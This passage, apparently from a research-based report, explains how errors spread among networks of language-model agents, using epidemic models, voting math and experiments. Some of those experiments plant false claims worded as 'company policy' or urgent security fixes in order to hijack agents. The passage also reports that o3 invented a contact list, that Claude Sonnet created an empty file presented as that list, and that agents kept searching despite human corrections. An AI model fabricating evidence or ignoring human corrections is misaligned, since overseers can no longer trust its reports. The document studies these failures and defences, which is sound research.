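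Opinions differ on whether the Remote Agent experiment changed much. Nayak and colleagues believed it had made NASA more willing to use highly autonomous systems on missions. Garret (2012), a former member of the team, called it "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster" in the talk *The Remote Agent Experiment*, and said it had failed to pave the way for other autonomous missions.

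### Spacecraft that coordinate with each other

Remote Agent controlled one spacecraft, whereas NASA's Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy software lets several divide up work without a leader. NASA tested it between August 2023 and May 2024 on Starling, a group of four small satellites in Earth orbit. One had drifted out of communication range of the others, so the published results cover three. *Advancing Autonomy in Distributed Space Systems*, by Adams, Frank and colleagues, explains that the satellites measured electrically charged gas in the upper atmosphere through its effect on GPS signals. Each could track only a few GPS satellites at a time, so they had to decide which of them would track which GPS satellites.

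Every craft sent the others its scores for the GPS satellites it could see. For each possible pairing of a craft with a GPS satellite, the software calculated

*α* × [*β* × exploration score + (1 − *β*) × measurement score],

and it added (1 − *α*) times a fixed reward for each GPS satellite that the group covered. Operators set the weights *α* and *β* between 0 and 1. Every craft then worked out the best plan for the whole group and carried out its own part. With identical information they would all reach the same plan, so nobody would need to give orders.

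In practice, the spacecraft often briefly held different information. Over about 96 minutes in March 2024, all three craft held the same plan in 893 of 2,709 time steps, or 33%, and agreement often lasted only a few seconds. In one disagreement, the third craft's plan assigned GPS satellite 8 to the fourth craft, while the fourth craft's plan assigned it to the third. If each followed its own plan, neither tracked the satellite. Adams and colleagues had expected such gaps because GPS satellites keep moving in and out of view, and they call the results preliminary. A missed measurement does little harm, but if two AI agents each expect the other to check a payment, the misunderstanding could be expensive.

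Starling also shows that oversight can lag far behind even over a short distance. A signal reaches low Earth orbit in a fraction of a second, but the team worked to a weekly cycle. The experiment ran on Friday and Saturday, the team analysed the data and prepared new commands on Monday and Tuesday, and others checked the commands on Wednesday and sent them on Thursday. NASA emphasises that the people in charge learned what the satellites had chosen to observe only afterwards. NASA has also simulated the software with up to 60 craft in lunar orbit, though a simulation may omit the radio and scheduling problems that the Starling team faced.

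The satellites were still in use in August 2026, when NASA's *Small Satellite Missions* (2026) reported a test of a new navigation system. Their extended mission is planned to end in December 2026, according to ISS Tracker's *Making multiple breakthroughs in spacecraft swarms*.

As of the end of 2026, the three small rovers described in JPL's *CADRE* have not been tested on the Moon, so they can't yet provide any evidence from there. They will explore as a team, communicating by radio with each other and with a base station on their lander. NASA plans about 14 days of experiments at Reiner Gamma, on the Moon's near side, and once thought the rovers might launch by early 2026. They are due to travel on IM-3, the third lunar mission of the company Intuitive Machines. In November 2026 the company was aiming for March or April 2027, according to Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call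 Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* (2026), but Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) notes that such dates are only targets until the rocket flies.

### How far the lessons apply to AI agents

The Forest Service's preformed decisions can be adapted fairly well to AI agents. An operator can give an agent a procedure for each kind of situation and tell it to stop when none fits. The agent still has to recognise the situation, though, and a language model may mistake an unfamiliar case for a familiar one. Daily records can also be adapted, and they take less work to keep, because the software that runs an agent can log every action without relying on the agent's own account.

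Incentives carry over to AI agents much less well. Rangers wanted promotion, and the Company's men wanted to keep their posts and their reputations. An AI agent generally has no career to lose, and although its operator can replace it, there is little reason to think that this prospect deters it as dismissal deterred a merchant. The company that sells the agent does have a reputation, so the threat of lost business may be a better deterrent for the seller. An operator also does not need to allow private trade to encourage exploration, because it can assign some agents to try new approaches and limit what they may spend.

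The Service also had to work to make its rangers think alike, whereas copies of one model start out that way. This makes their behaviour more uniform, but Kaufman's worry about excessive consensus then applies from the start. Starling's software was designed to reach a common plan just by sharing information, but copies of a language model can't rely on this, because even they don't always give the same answer to the same question.

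Spacecraft engineers can work with a short list of permitted actions, an advantage that most operators of AI agents lack. The Starling software chose which GPS signals to track. Remote Agent had wider powers, but engineers for each of the craft's systems could review the commands it issued in the planned scenarios. An agent with a web browser and a command line has too many possible actions for anyone to review this way. Operators can reduce the number by removing tools that the agent doesn't need.

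Safe mode may be the most useful of these ideas, since it limits damage before anyone understands the fault. Authority that expires unless someone renews it can have a similar effect. But an operator first has to find a state in which the system can safely wait. A spacecraft can usually drift for a week with its panels facing the Sun, but an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave both databases incomplete, and other agents may keep using them.

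## How does one agent's error spread through a network?

When an agent stops halfway through moving customer records, the harm depends largely on which other agents use those records before anyone repairs them. An error propagates when it passes from one agent to others that rely on its output. Researchers model propagation with the mathematics used for epidemics and fashions, which helps to show how soon an operator must correct an error. These models fit language-model agents less well than they fit viruses, because an agent can question or change what it receives.

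### The routes an error can take

An error spreads most directly when one agent uses another's output as input. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate plain-text request that omits the departure airport and the class of ticket. A booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it buys a business-class fare from the wrong airport. Neither agent wrote anything obviously false. A form with a blank field for the airport would have prompted the booking agent to stop and ask.

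An error can also spread through a shared memory or data store, without any message between agents. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list in mid-2025. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file named as if it held the 93 contacts. Agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Reid and colleagues attribute this resistance to the agents' stored memories and files, which outlasted each correction.

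An agent that delegates work can pass on its errors as instructions. Suppose a coordinator misreads an order to archive old accounts as an order to delete them, and divides the job among five agents. Each may do its part perfectly, so checking whether they followed their instructions would not reveal the mistake. Authority can spread in the same way. Reid and colleagues describe a "confused deputy", an agent that uses its own permissions to carry out a request from an agent that lacks them. They also describe "orphaned instances", which keep running after someone has shut down the supervisor that started them. Stopping the agent that made a mistake may therefore not stop other agents from acting on it.

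Agents that can see each other's answers may also imitate them. Reid and colleagues link this imitation to companies training language models to be agreeable to users. Every agent that switches to the majority's answer makes the majority look larger to the next agent, even if no agent has found new evidence.

The same mistake can also arise separately in copies of one model. If fifty copies misread the same ambiguous instruction, blocking the messages between them won't prevent the mistake. The logs might look much like those of an error that spread, and an investigator could waste hours looking for a single agent that started it.

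### Errors along a chain

Suppose that fifty agents work in a chain. Each does its step correctly with probability 0.99, and no agent repairs an earlier mistake. The probability that the whole job is right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

For the whole job to be right 99% of the time, each agent could make a mistake only about once in 5,000 steps.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another. But agents built on the same model may fail on the same jobs. If all fifty agents failed on the same 1% of jobs and no others, the chain would get 99% of jobs right. For a given error rate per agent, shared mistakes therefore make a chain more reliable, because the failures fall on fewer jobs.

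Repair makes a large difference too. Let *x* be the probability that the work is right when it reaches an agent, and *r* the probability that an agent fixes wrong work. The probability that the work is right when it leaves the agent is

0.99*x* + *r*(1 − *x*).

If *r* is 10%, the job is right about 91% of the time after fifty steps, and a longer chain hardly changes this. If *r* is only 2%, the job is still right 74% of the time after fifty steps. But agents may not repair much. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a three-agent system in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

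### How lag determines whether an error grows

In a chain, each agent has one reader, but in many networks several agents read the same output. The reproduction number *R* is the average number of further agents to which one mistaken agent passes its error before someone corrects it:

*R* = readers per hour × chance that a reader adopts the error × hours until correction.

With 4 readers an hour, a 5% chance of adoption and a correction after 3 hours, *R* is 4 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.6. Those 0.6 agents mislead another 0.36 on average, and so on. The expected total, including the agent that made the mistake, is

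1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

If correction takes 10 hours, *R* is 2 and the expected number of newly affected agents doubles each round. After five rounds the total would be 63, more than the fifty agents in the earlier example, so growth must slow as fewer unaffected agents remain.

The threshold is a lag of 5 hours, where *R* is 1. Small delays matter most just below it. The expected total is 5 agents with a lag of 4 hours, 10 with 4.5 hours and 20 with 4.75 hours. If an operator's corrections usually take 4 hours, a reviewer's absence of 45 minutes could quadruple the expected total.

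*R* is an average, and how far a single error spreads also depends a lot on chance. If readers arrive at random, about 55% of errors reach no other agent when *R* is 0.6. When *R* is 2, about 20% still die out by chance, so a few harmless incidents are poor evidence that a network is safe.

The formula applies when each agent stays wrong for the full lag after adopting the error, as when someone has to find and correct the agents one by one. If a halt instead stops every agent at once, the expected number of mistaken agents, with the same 4 readers and 5% chance, grows by about 22% an hour until the halt, reaching 1.8 after 3 hours and 7.4 after 10. The error therefore spreads even if the halt comes within 5 hours, but a late halt does much less harm than slow individual corrections.

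*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) models the spread of a single false claim. It sorts agents into those that haven't received the claim, those that have received it but not repeated it, those that repeat it, and those that reject it. The claim's reproduction number falls if agents are less likely to adopt it, either because more of them have checked the facts beforehand or because more reject it on receiving it. The number also falls if correction comes sooner, and halving the chance of adoption reduces it as much as halving the lag before correction. In the model, an agent can adopt the claim again after a correction wears off, which could happen when a long-running agent clears old messages from its memory.

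### How topology sets the threshold

A single reproduction number poorly summarises a network in which some agents have many more neighbours than others. Mathematicians instead describe the links in an adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column for each agent. An entry is 1 if the row's agent and the column's agent are linked, and 0 otherwise.

The matrix's largest eigenvalue measures how fast the possible paths for an error multiply. If every agent starts with a score of 1, and each round its score is replaced by the sum of its neighbours' scores, the eigenvalue is the average factor by which the scores grow per round over many rounds. In a ring, every agent has two neighbours, so the scores double each round and the eigenvalue is 2. In an all-to-all network of fifty agents, every agent has 49 neighbours, so it is 49. In a star of the same size, the coordinator adds up 49 scores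 but each worker takes only the coordinator's, so the scores grow 49-fold every two rounds and the eigenvalue is the square root of 49, or 7.

Let *β* be the chance that a mistaken agent passes its error to a particular neighbour before correction. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié prove in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* that if *β* times the largest eigenvalue is below 1, an outbreak that starts small affects only a small share of a large network on average. The table applies their formulas to fifty agents. Each agent reads each neighbour's output at random times, once an hour on average, and has a 5% chance of adopting an error each time it reads one.

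| Network | Largest eigenvalue | Lag at the threshold | Average number of agents affected with a 3-hour lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 13.9 hours | 1.3 |
| Star | 7 | 3.1 hours | 7.8 if the coordinator errs first, 2.1 if a worker does |
| All-to-all | 49 | 25 minutes | nearly all 50 |

An operator who takes three hours to correct errors might therefore manage with a ring but not with an all-to-all network. In a star, most of the checking should go to the coordinator. The eigenvalue never exceeds the largest number of neighbours that any agent has (*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*, 2025), which is a useful bound when there are too many agents to calculate it by hand.

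Crossing the threshold doesn't always produce a large outbreak. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) argues that, in all the published virus models on two-way networks, topology affects the threshold only through the largest eigenvalue. But Draief and colleagues show that the number of affected agents doesn't jump at the threshold in a ring or a star if agents can't adopt an error again after correction. In a ring, one agent that rejects the error stops it in that direction, and the average number affected rises smoothly from 3 at the threshold (*β* = 0.5) to about 9 when *β* is 0.8. Staying below the threshold limits the spread in any network, but exceeding it is much worse in an all-to-all network than in a ring.

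The comparison also assumes that more links mean more reading. Other agents read an agent's output twice an hour in the ring and 49 times an hour in the all-to-all network. Niu and colleagues prove that the reproduction number is the same in every topology if each mistaken agent has a fixed total amount of communication to divide among its neighbours and all agents are equally easy to mislead. Operators should therefore track how often agents read each other's work as well as who can read it.

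Removing links makes it harder for agents to check their answers with each other. In an example from Niu and colleagues, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time and must reach 90% accuracy by taking a majority vote with their neighbours. Each agent needs at least 16 neighbours to do this, if the agents' errors are independent. A mistaken agent exposes each neighbour to its error 0.12 times on average. If agents adopt a third of the errors they meet, *R* is 0.12 × 16 ÷ 3 = 0.64, and the network can be both accurate enough and below the threshold. If they adopt two thirds, *R* is 1.28, and no network can be both.

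Niu and colleagues also simulated the spread. When *R* was 0.64, the error still reached at least seven of the 32 agents in 4.6% of runs. When each agent had 30 neighbours and *R* was 1.2, it did so in 19.6% of runs. In a network this small, the risk rises gradually around the threshold.

### When an agent waits for several neighbours

Many decisions depend on how many others have already changed, whereas epidemic models treat each contact as a separate chance of infection. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) gives each agent a threshold, the fraction of its neighbours that must change before it does. A single mistaken neighbour can change an agent with *k* neighbours only if the agent's threshold is at most 1/*k*, in which case Watts calls the agent vulnerable.

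This reverses the ranking of the ring and the all-to-all network. Suppose every agent's threshold is 30%. In the ring, each agent has only two neighbours, so one mistaken neighbour is 50% of them and the error travels all the way round. In the all-to-all network, one mistaken agent is only 2% of anyone's neighbours, so the error doesn't spread until 15 agents are wrong, and then all the others adopt it. In the star, an error spreads to every worker if the coordinator makes it, but goes no further if a single worker does.

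Watts finds that one agent can set off a very large cascade only if the vulnerable agents form a connected group that extends across the network. Such cascades can't happen if agents have too few links for the error to travel along, or so many that each neighbour has too little influence. For a large random network in which every agent's threshold is 20%, his condition allows them when agents have between about 1 and 5.8 neighbours on average. Near the upper limit, most shocks die out but a rare one affects nearly every agent, so a long record of stability is weak evidence that the next shock will die out.

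Simulations based on language models show similar tipping. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents using four models' probabilities of choosing each of two words, given their last five interactions. After all the agents had settled on one word, the researchers added a committed minority that always used the other. On the network where the number of links per agent varied most, the median minority needed to tip the population, across conditions, was 3% if it held the best-connected positions, 16% if placed at random and 35% if it held the worst-connected ones.

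For most of the models, sparse networks were easier to tip than all-to-all ones, which fits Watts's argument that each neighbour has less influence on an agent with many neighbours. An agent that keeps repeating a false claim because nobody has corrected it resembles a member of the committed minority. However, neither word in the experiment was right or wrong, and an agent that could check a fact might resist for longer.

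### Voting among agents that share mistakes

An operator can try to catch errors by asking several agents the same question and taking the majority answer. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two agents or all three are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. This assumes that wrong agents give the same wrong answer, as they must on a yes-or-no question. If the agents always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and the operator has paid for two extra votes that don't reduce the error rate.

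Most groups are somewhere in between. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) estimates how many independent votes *N* correlated votes are worth:

*N* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*],

where *ρ* is the average correlation between two agents' errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten language models that judged other models' answers and found that they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Unanimous agreement among the ten was therefore much weaker evidence than it looked.

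Correlated errors also undermine the 32-agent example. An agent with 16 neighbours takes a majority vote of 17 answers, including its own. If the errors had a correlation of 0.2, those 17 votes would be worth about four independent ones. A majority vote of four independent agents, each right 65% of the time, is right only about 72% of the time. The formula is a rough guide to majority votes, but 72% is far below 90%.

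Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong answers are presumably tempting to anyone, so shared training may not explain the whole difference, but shared errors make a vote among models less reliable whatever their cause.

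In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the right answer. Correlated errors are probably only part of the reason, since the vote also weighted weak and strong models equally.

Thresholds can also fail when agents share a mistake. In the all-to-all network where agents wait for 30% of their neighbours, one mistaken agent convinces nobody. But if an ambiguous instruction misleads 15 copies of a model at once, the other 35 agents adopt the mistake.

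### Where the models fail for language-model agents

A language-model agent may rewrite what it receives before passing it on, so Yu, Lu and colleagues (*From Local Errors to System Failures*, 2026) measure how each agent responds to an error. They run the same task with and without a planted error, and another language model scores how much each agent's inputs and outputs differ between the two runs. The researchers do this for several kinds of error, such as false facts and irrelevant material, because one kind can turn into another.

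If three agents in a chain multiply the size of a single kind of error by 0.5, 1.2 and 0.8, the final answer has 48% of the original error. The middle agent increases the error, but the chain as a whole reduces it. Across test conditions, Yu and colleagues' predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. Their predictions were therefore good at ranking conditions by how much an error affected them, which is easier than predicting the size of the damage.

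Their method also avoids a weakness of the eigenvalue, which describes what happens when an error can circulate indefinitely. In a one-way chain, an error cannot return to an earlier agent, so the largest eigenvalue is zero. The threshold rule would classify the chain as safe at any lag, even though the first agent's mistake can reach all the others. Many AI workflows are one-way or run for a fixed number of rounds, so following the error step by step suits them better.

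The chance of adoption also isn't constant. An agent may accept a wrong invoice number from a single message but need several colleagues to agree before it accepts a surprising claim, so both the epidemic and the threshold models could apply in one network. A copy of the model that made a mistake may be less likely than a different model to notice it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits an epidemic-style model to teams of language-model agents and reproduces the fast spread in highly connected teams. However, it estimates the rates from the same outbreaks it describes, so the good fit doesn't show that an operator could have predicted them.

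Correction is also less clear-cut in practice than in the models. An agent can stop repeating an error while the file it wrote stays in a shared folder, as happened with the empty contact list. The lag should therefore be measured until someone has dealt with the file too. A partial correction may make an error harder to find. If an agent doubted the figure of 93 contacts and wrote "roughly 90" instead, an operator searching the records for "93" would miss the new version.

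## What have experiments on error spread among language-model agents found?

The models of contagion depend on numbers that have to be measured, especially the chance that an agent adopts an error it reads. Researchers usually estimate them by planting an error in a small team of agents and following it. *From Spark to Fire* did this in six software frameworks for building agent teams. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted false figures in a chain of agents that wrote financial reports. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave false passages to some members of a debating group in which no agent had instructions to deceive. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, mainly tracked hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce on their own and present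 as fact.

| Study | Models running the agents | Tasks | Arrangement | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Spark to Fire* | Not named | Data analysis, competition mathematics, school science | 3 or 4 agents in a chain, a star or an all-to-all network | One false claim, planted in an agent's instructions or in a message |
| Singh and Pawar | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reports on company accounts | Chain of 4 | 346 false figures, planted after the first step |
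| Becker and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B | Commonsense, factual and moral questions | Mostly 3 agents in a debate | A false passage, given to 1, 2 or all 3 agents |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B | Writing about ten topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire | Mostly chains of 2 or 3 | Mostly the models' own errors |

### How far a planted error travels

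In one experiment in *From Spark to Fire*, the researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the instructions of the agent that started the work. They counted another agent as mistaken if it relied on the notice or passed it on, but not if it mentioned the notice only to reject it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up mistaken, and in the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. Some teams had an agent that reviewed the others' work, but this didn't reliably stop the error.

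The error spread differently in each topology. In the chains it advanced one agent at a time. In the stars it jumped to the workers once the coordinator adopted it, and in the all-to-all networks it reached nearly every agent within three steps. In the two star frameworks, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached an average of 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. This difference fits the earlier calculation for a star.

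The notice probably achieved near-total spread partly because the researchers planted it in the first agent's instructions, which developers train language models to obey. When the researchers instead inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final result in less than 12% of runs for every combination of framework and task except MetaGPT agents working on mathematics problems, where it did so in 46.7%.

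Small changes in wording made the same kind of claim much more likely to reach the final result. When the message presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, the claim reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, but in 32% to 52% of runs in CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star topology, so topology alone can't explain the difference. The researchers suspect that it comes from how each framework routes messages.

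They designed these messages as attacks, but an honest agent could write something similar. A coordinator that misreads a company rule will probably tell its workers that its mistaken version is company policy.

A more capable model may be worse at resisting such messages if it follows instructions more faithfully. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, summarises MAS-FIRE, a study of 15 kinds of fault planted in agent teams. On a fault called "blind trust", GPT-5 scored 6.3% and the older DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. According to Meiklejohn's summary, the gap was due to GPT-5's strict compliance. A result on one fault type is weak evidence about models in general, but it is a reason not to assume that each new model will make a team safer.

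### From a false figure to an approved conclusion

An error can also change form as it spreads. In the chain that Singh and Pawar built, only the researcher agent sees a company's official filings. It extracts figures from them, and an analyst calculates changes and ratios from those figures. A writer then turns the results into a report, and a reviewer checks that the report is consistent.

In one example, Boeing's cost of goods sold is given as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3%. The writer attributes the rise to supply-chain problems, and the reviewer approves the reasoning. The reviewer's check cannot catch the error, because the conclusion follows from the false figure and nothing in the report contradicts that figure.

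To measure how well a checker could find such errors, Singh and Pawar asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious claims at each stage without seeing the filings. It flagged 72% of the false figures after the researcher's step, 60% after the analyst's, 53% after the writer's and 51% after the reviewer's. The share caught by a simple program that compared figures with the correct ones also fell over the stages, from 92% to 67%. By the end, 23.7% of the errors escaped both checks.

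Some of this decline may be harmless, because a checker can't flag a false figure that is no longer in the text. In a separate experiment without any checks, about a third of the false figures were gone by the time the writer had finished. However, a percentage that the analyst calculated from a false figure could still be in the report.

That separate experiment, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, tested a program that checked the figures at each handoff and attached corrections for the next agent. The table gives the reported chance that an error escaped each check, followed by a recalculation.

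| Handoff | Reported chance of escape | Chance of escape for errors still in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 24.6% | about 22% |
| Analyst to writer | 48.3% | about 26% |
| Writer to reviewer | 89.3% | about 57% |

The reported rates are shares of all 346 planted errors, including those that had already disappeared. Only about 85 were left at the last handoff, where the check flagged 37. That is 10.7% of all the planted errors, but about 43% of those left, if the check flagged only errors that were still in the text. Errors do seem harder to catch once they are in prose, but the last check missed a smaller share of the remaining errors than the reported 89.3%.

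Singh and Pawar multiply the three reported rates to predict that 10.6% of errors will survive all three checks, but 16.2% survived. They attribute the gap to changes in how agents wrote the figures, such as rounding. However, multiplying the rates is valid only if the checks miss errors independently, and these checks mostly caught the same errors. The first flagged 75.4% of the errors, and all three together flagged 76.9%. A company that adds two more copies of a check may therefore get little extra protection.

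Without any checks, 60.7% of the false figures survived to the final report. A single check at the end left 58.4%, and checks at every handoff left 16.2%. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But their final check could only report an error, because no agent remained to correct it. Sending the report back for revision might have removed many more false figures, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

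Even the early corrections were often incomplete. In 87 of 266 catches, the next agent removed the false figure but didn't replace it with the correct one. A language model rated the quality of reports with early checks at 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those checked at the end. The model didn't have access to the true figures, so it couldn't score the reports on accuracy.

### A defence that records where claims come from

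*From Spark to Fire* also tests a defence that inspects each message before delivery without changing the network's topology. The defence splits the message into single claims and records in a graph where each claim came from, which claims support or contradict it, and whether anything has confirmed it.

The software then gives each claim a colour. A claim is green if the confirmed claims already imply it, red if it contradicts one of them, and yellow if neither is true. In fast mode, the software forwards yellow claims with a warning. In balanced mode, it verifies those from influential agents, such as coordinators, and in strict mode it verifies them all. To verify a claim, it searches a knowledge base and has a language model judge the evidence.

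If a message contains a red claim, the software returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of attempts, the software removes any claim that is still red and delivers the rest of the message.

Suppose an agent writes, "The table has 14 columns. Under the new policy, load it from server B." If the software has already confirmed the number of columns, the first claim is green. The second is new, so it is yellow. The fast mode would pass it on with a warning. The strict mode would look it up, find that the data is still on server A, and send the message back. If the software can't confirm or refute the claim, it stays unconfirmed even if ten agents repeat it. This should weaken the imitation described in the previous section.

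The researchers tested the defence in three frameworks, one for each topology. The final result was free of the planted claim in 89% of runs in the fast mode, 93% in the balanced mode and 94% in the strict mode. When each agent instead reviewed its own messages before sending them, the figure was 32%.

These averages include plainly worded claims, which rarely spread anyway. For claims presented as policy or security fixes, self-review succeeded in only about 6% of runs on average, and the fast mode in about 86%. In a smaller test with no defence, the success rate was 2.2%. LangGraph was the hardest framework to protect. The fast mode stopped only 58% of the policy claims there, though the strict mode stopped 85%.

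The strict mode kept the planted claim out of only five percentage points more runs than the fast mode, but it used 2.7 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) for each usable result without the claim. It also took an average of 218 seconds per usable result, compared with 150 for the fast mode and 92 for self-review.

Dividing messages into claims helps because a defence can remove one claim and leave the next agent the rest of the message to work with. Of two rival defences, one judged whole messages and the other judged the route that work took between agents. They kept the planted claim out of the final result in 79% and 76% of runs respectively, but usually by disrupting the work, and only 11% and 16% of runs produced a usable result.

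Blocking was essential to the defence. When the researchers kept the screening but switched off the part that quarantines claims and returns messages, the success rate fell to 3.1%, barely better than with no defence.

The main weakness is that the researchers built the knowledge base themselves. Few operators have a reliable reference for everything their agents discuss, and a wrong entry could make the software treat true claims as contradictions. The first screening can also let unsupported claims through. In a test on human-labelled claims, it marked 2.3% of the unsupported ones as green.

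### When groups correct errors

Jamshidi and colleagues found that errors shrank as they passed along a chain of agents. They divided each answer into claims, compared the claims with reference facts, and asked a language model to judge them. They then scored the answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more unsupported content. The average score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last in chains of three agents, and from 0.41 to 0.35 in chains of two.

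Those averages probably overstate the correction. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 seems always to have gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third, since each model's average score matches the average for its position. The score could therefore have fallen simply because Llama 3 writes answers that score lower. In a further test that varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it went first and about 0.33 when it went last. This suggests that the chain reduced the score by about a fifth, rather than by more than a third as in the main runs.

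A lower score also didn't mean a more accurate answer. Factual accuracy fell slightly in the longer chain, from 0.789 for the first agent to 0.769 for the last. The researchers tracked claims as they passed between agents. The next agent corrected 35% of them, weakened a false claim in 19%, and made 7% worse. Another 4% were true claims that it spoiled or removed. It deleted a further 11% altogether, and an agent can avoid false statements by making fewer statements. A single agent that could look up documents had an accuracy of 0.815, higher than the chain's.

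Becker and colleagues made a fairer comparison between groups and individuals. They compared each debate with the majority answer from three copies of the same model that answered independently, with the same number of copies having read the false passage in both conditions. When one of the three was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the majority answer. On moral questions, it was worse by 7 to 12 percentage points for all three models when the debaters decided by voting. Debate gives the misinformed agent a chance to persuade the others, who can otherwise outvote it.

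The result reversed when most of the group was misinformed. Debate then improved accuracy over the simple vote by up to 24 percentage points when the debaters voted. GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B benefited on all three kinds of question, but Llama 3.3 benefited only on some and did worse on the commonsense questions. Debate helped even when all three agents had read the same false passage, possibly because having to give reasons led them to compare the passage with what the model already knew.

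The misinformed agents did more damage mainly because they disagreed more often. An agent without the passage was no more likely to switch to a misinformed agent's answer than to the answer of any other agent that disagreed with it.

True information sometimes spread better than false information. On the commonsense questions, giving a true passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent did 25% to 28% of the harm of giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on factual questions, and GLM-4.7-Flash showed no difference. A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy when the debaters voted, with no significant loss when the passage was true.

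Groups of agents seem to correct errors best when their members can check them against other information. In the chains of Jamshidi and colleagues, every agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, and could also draw on a good deal of general knowledge about DNA or photosynthesis. Singh and Pawar's later agents received only the previous agent's text, and general knowledge is rarely enough to tell whether a company's costs were $63 billion or $71 billion. Going back over the work may also help. In Meiklejohn's summary of MAS-FIRE, one-way chains were extremely vulnerable, while teams that worked in repeated rounds were resilient, with figures of 79% to 91%. But the studies differ in many other ways, and none varied only the agents' access to the original material.

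### How often teams fail without planted errors

Experiments that plant an error can't show how often agent teams make errors on their own. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected records of agent teams at work and classified what went wrong. In an early edition, experts studied five systems across 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the collection later grew to more than 1,600 records from seven systems. The models belonged to the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, which are all now old.

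The researchers sorted failures into 14 kinds in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 42% of the failures were in specification (such as unclear instructions or badly defined roles), 37% in misalignment between agents, and 21% in verification. These are shares of the failures found, so an operator can't tell from them how often a team will fail.

The label "misalignment between agents" also covers failures that could happen to an agent working alone. A more detailed breakdown in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives this group 32.3%. The largest part, 13.2%, is of this kind and consists of agents whose actions don't match their stated reasoning. Ignoring another agent's input accounts for 1.9%, and withholding information for 0.8%. Missing or incorrect verification accounts for 17.3% in total, so by this count accepting bad work is a more common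 problem in teams than failing to pass information on.

Cemri and colleagues argued that better models wouldn't be enough, because even capable people fail in a badly designed organisation. Their own attempts to define roles more clearly and coordinate the agents better weren't enough either.

Later work has mostly applied or revised the categories instead of repeating the count with newer models. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found two of the same problems in teams that estimated probabilities. In one, agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In the other, later agents in a chain gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

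*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep their own private records and may work for different principals. Some older failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, can't occur there, but new ones do. For example, an agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) looks only at discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often groups have the same problems and recover.

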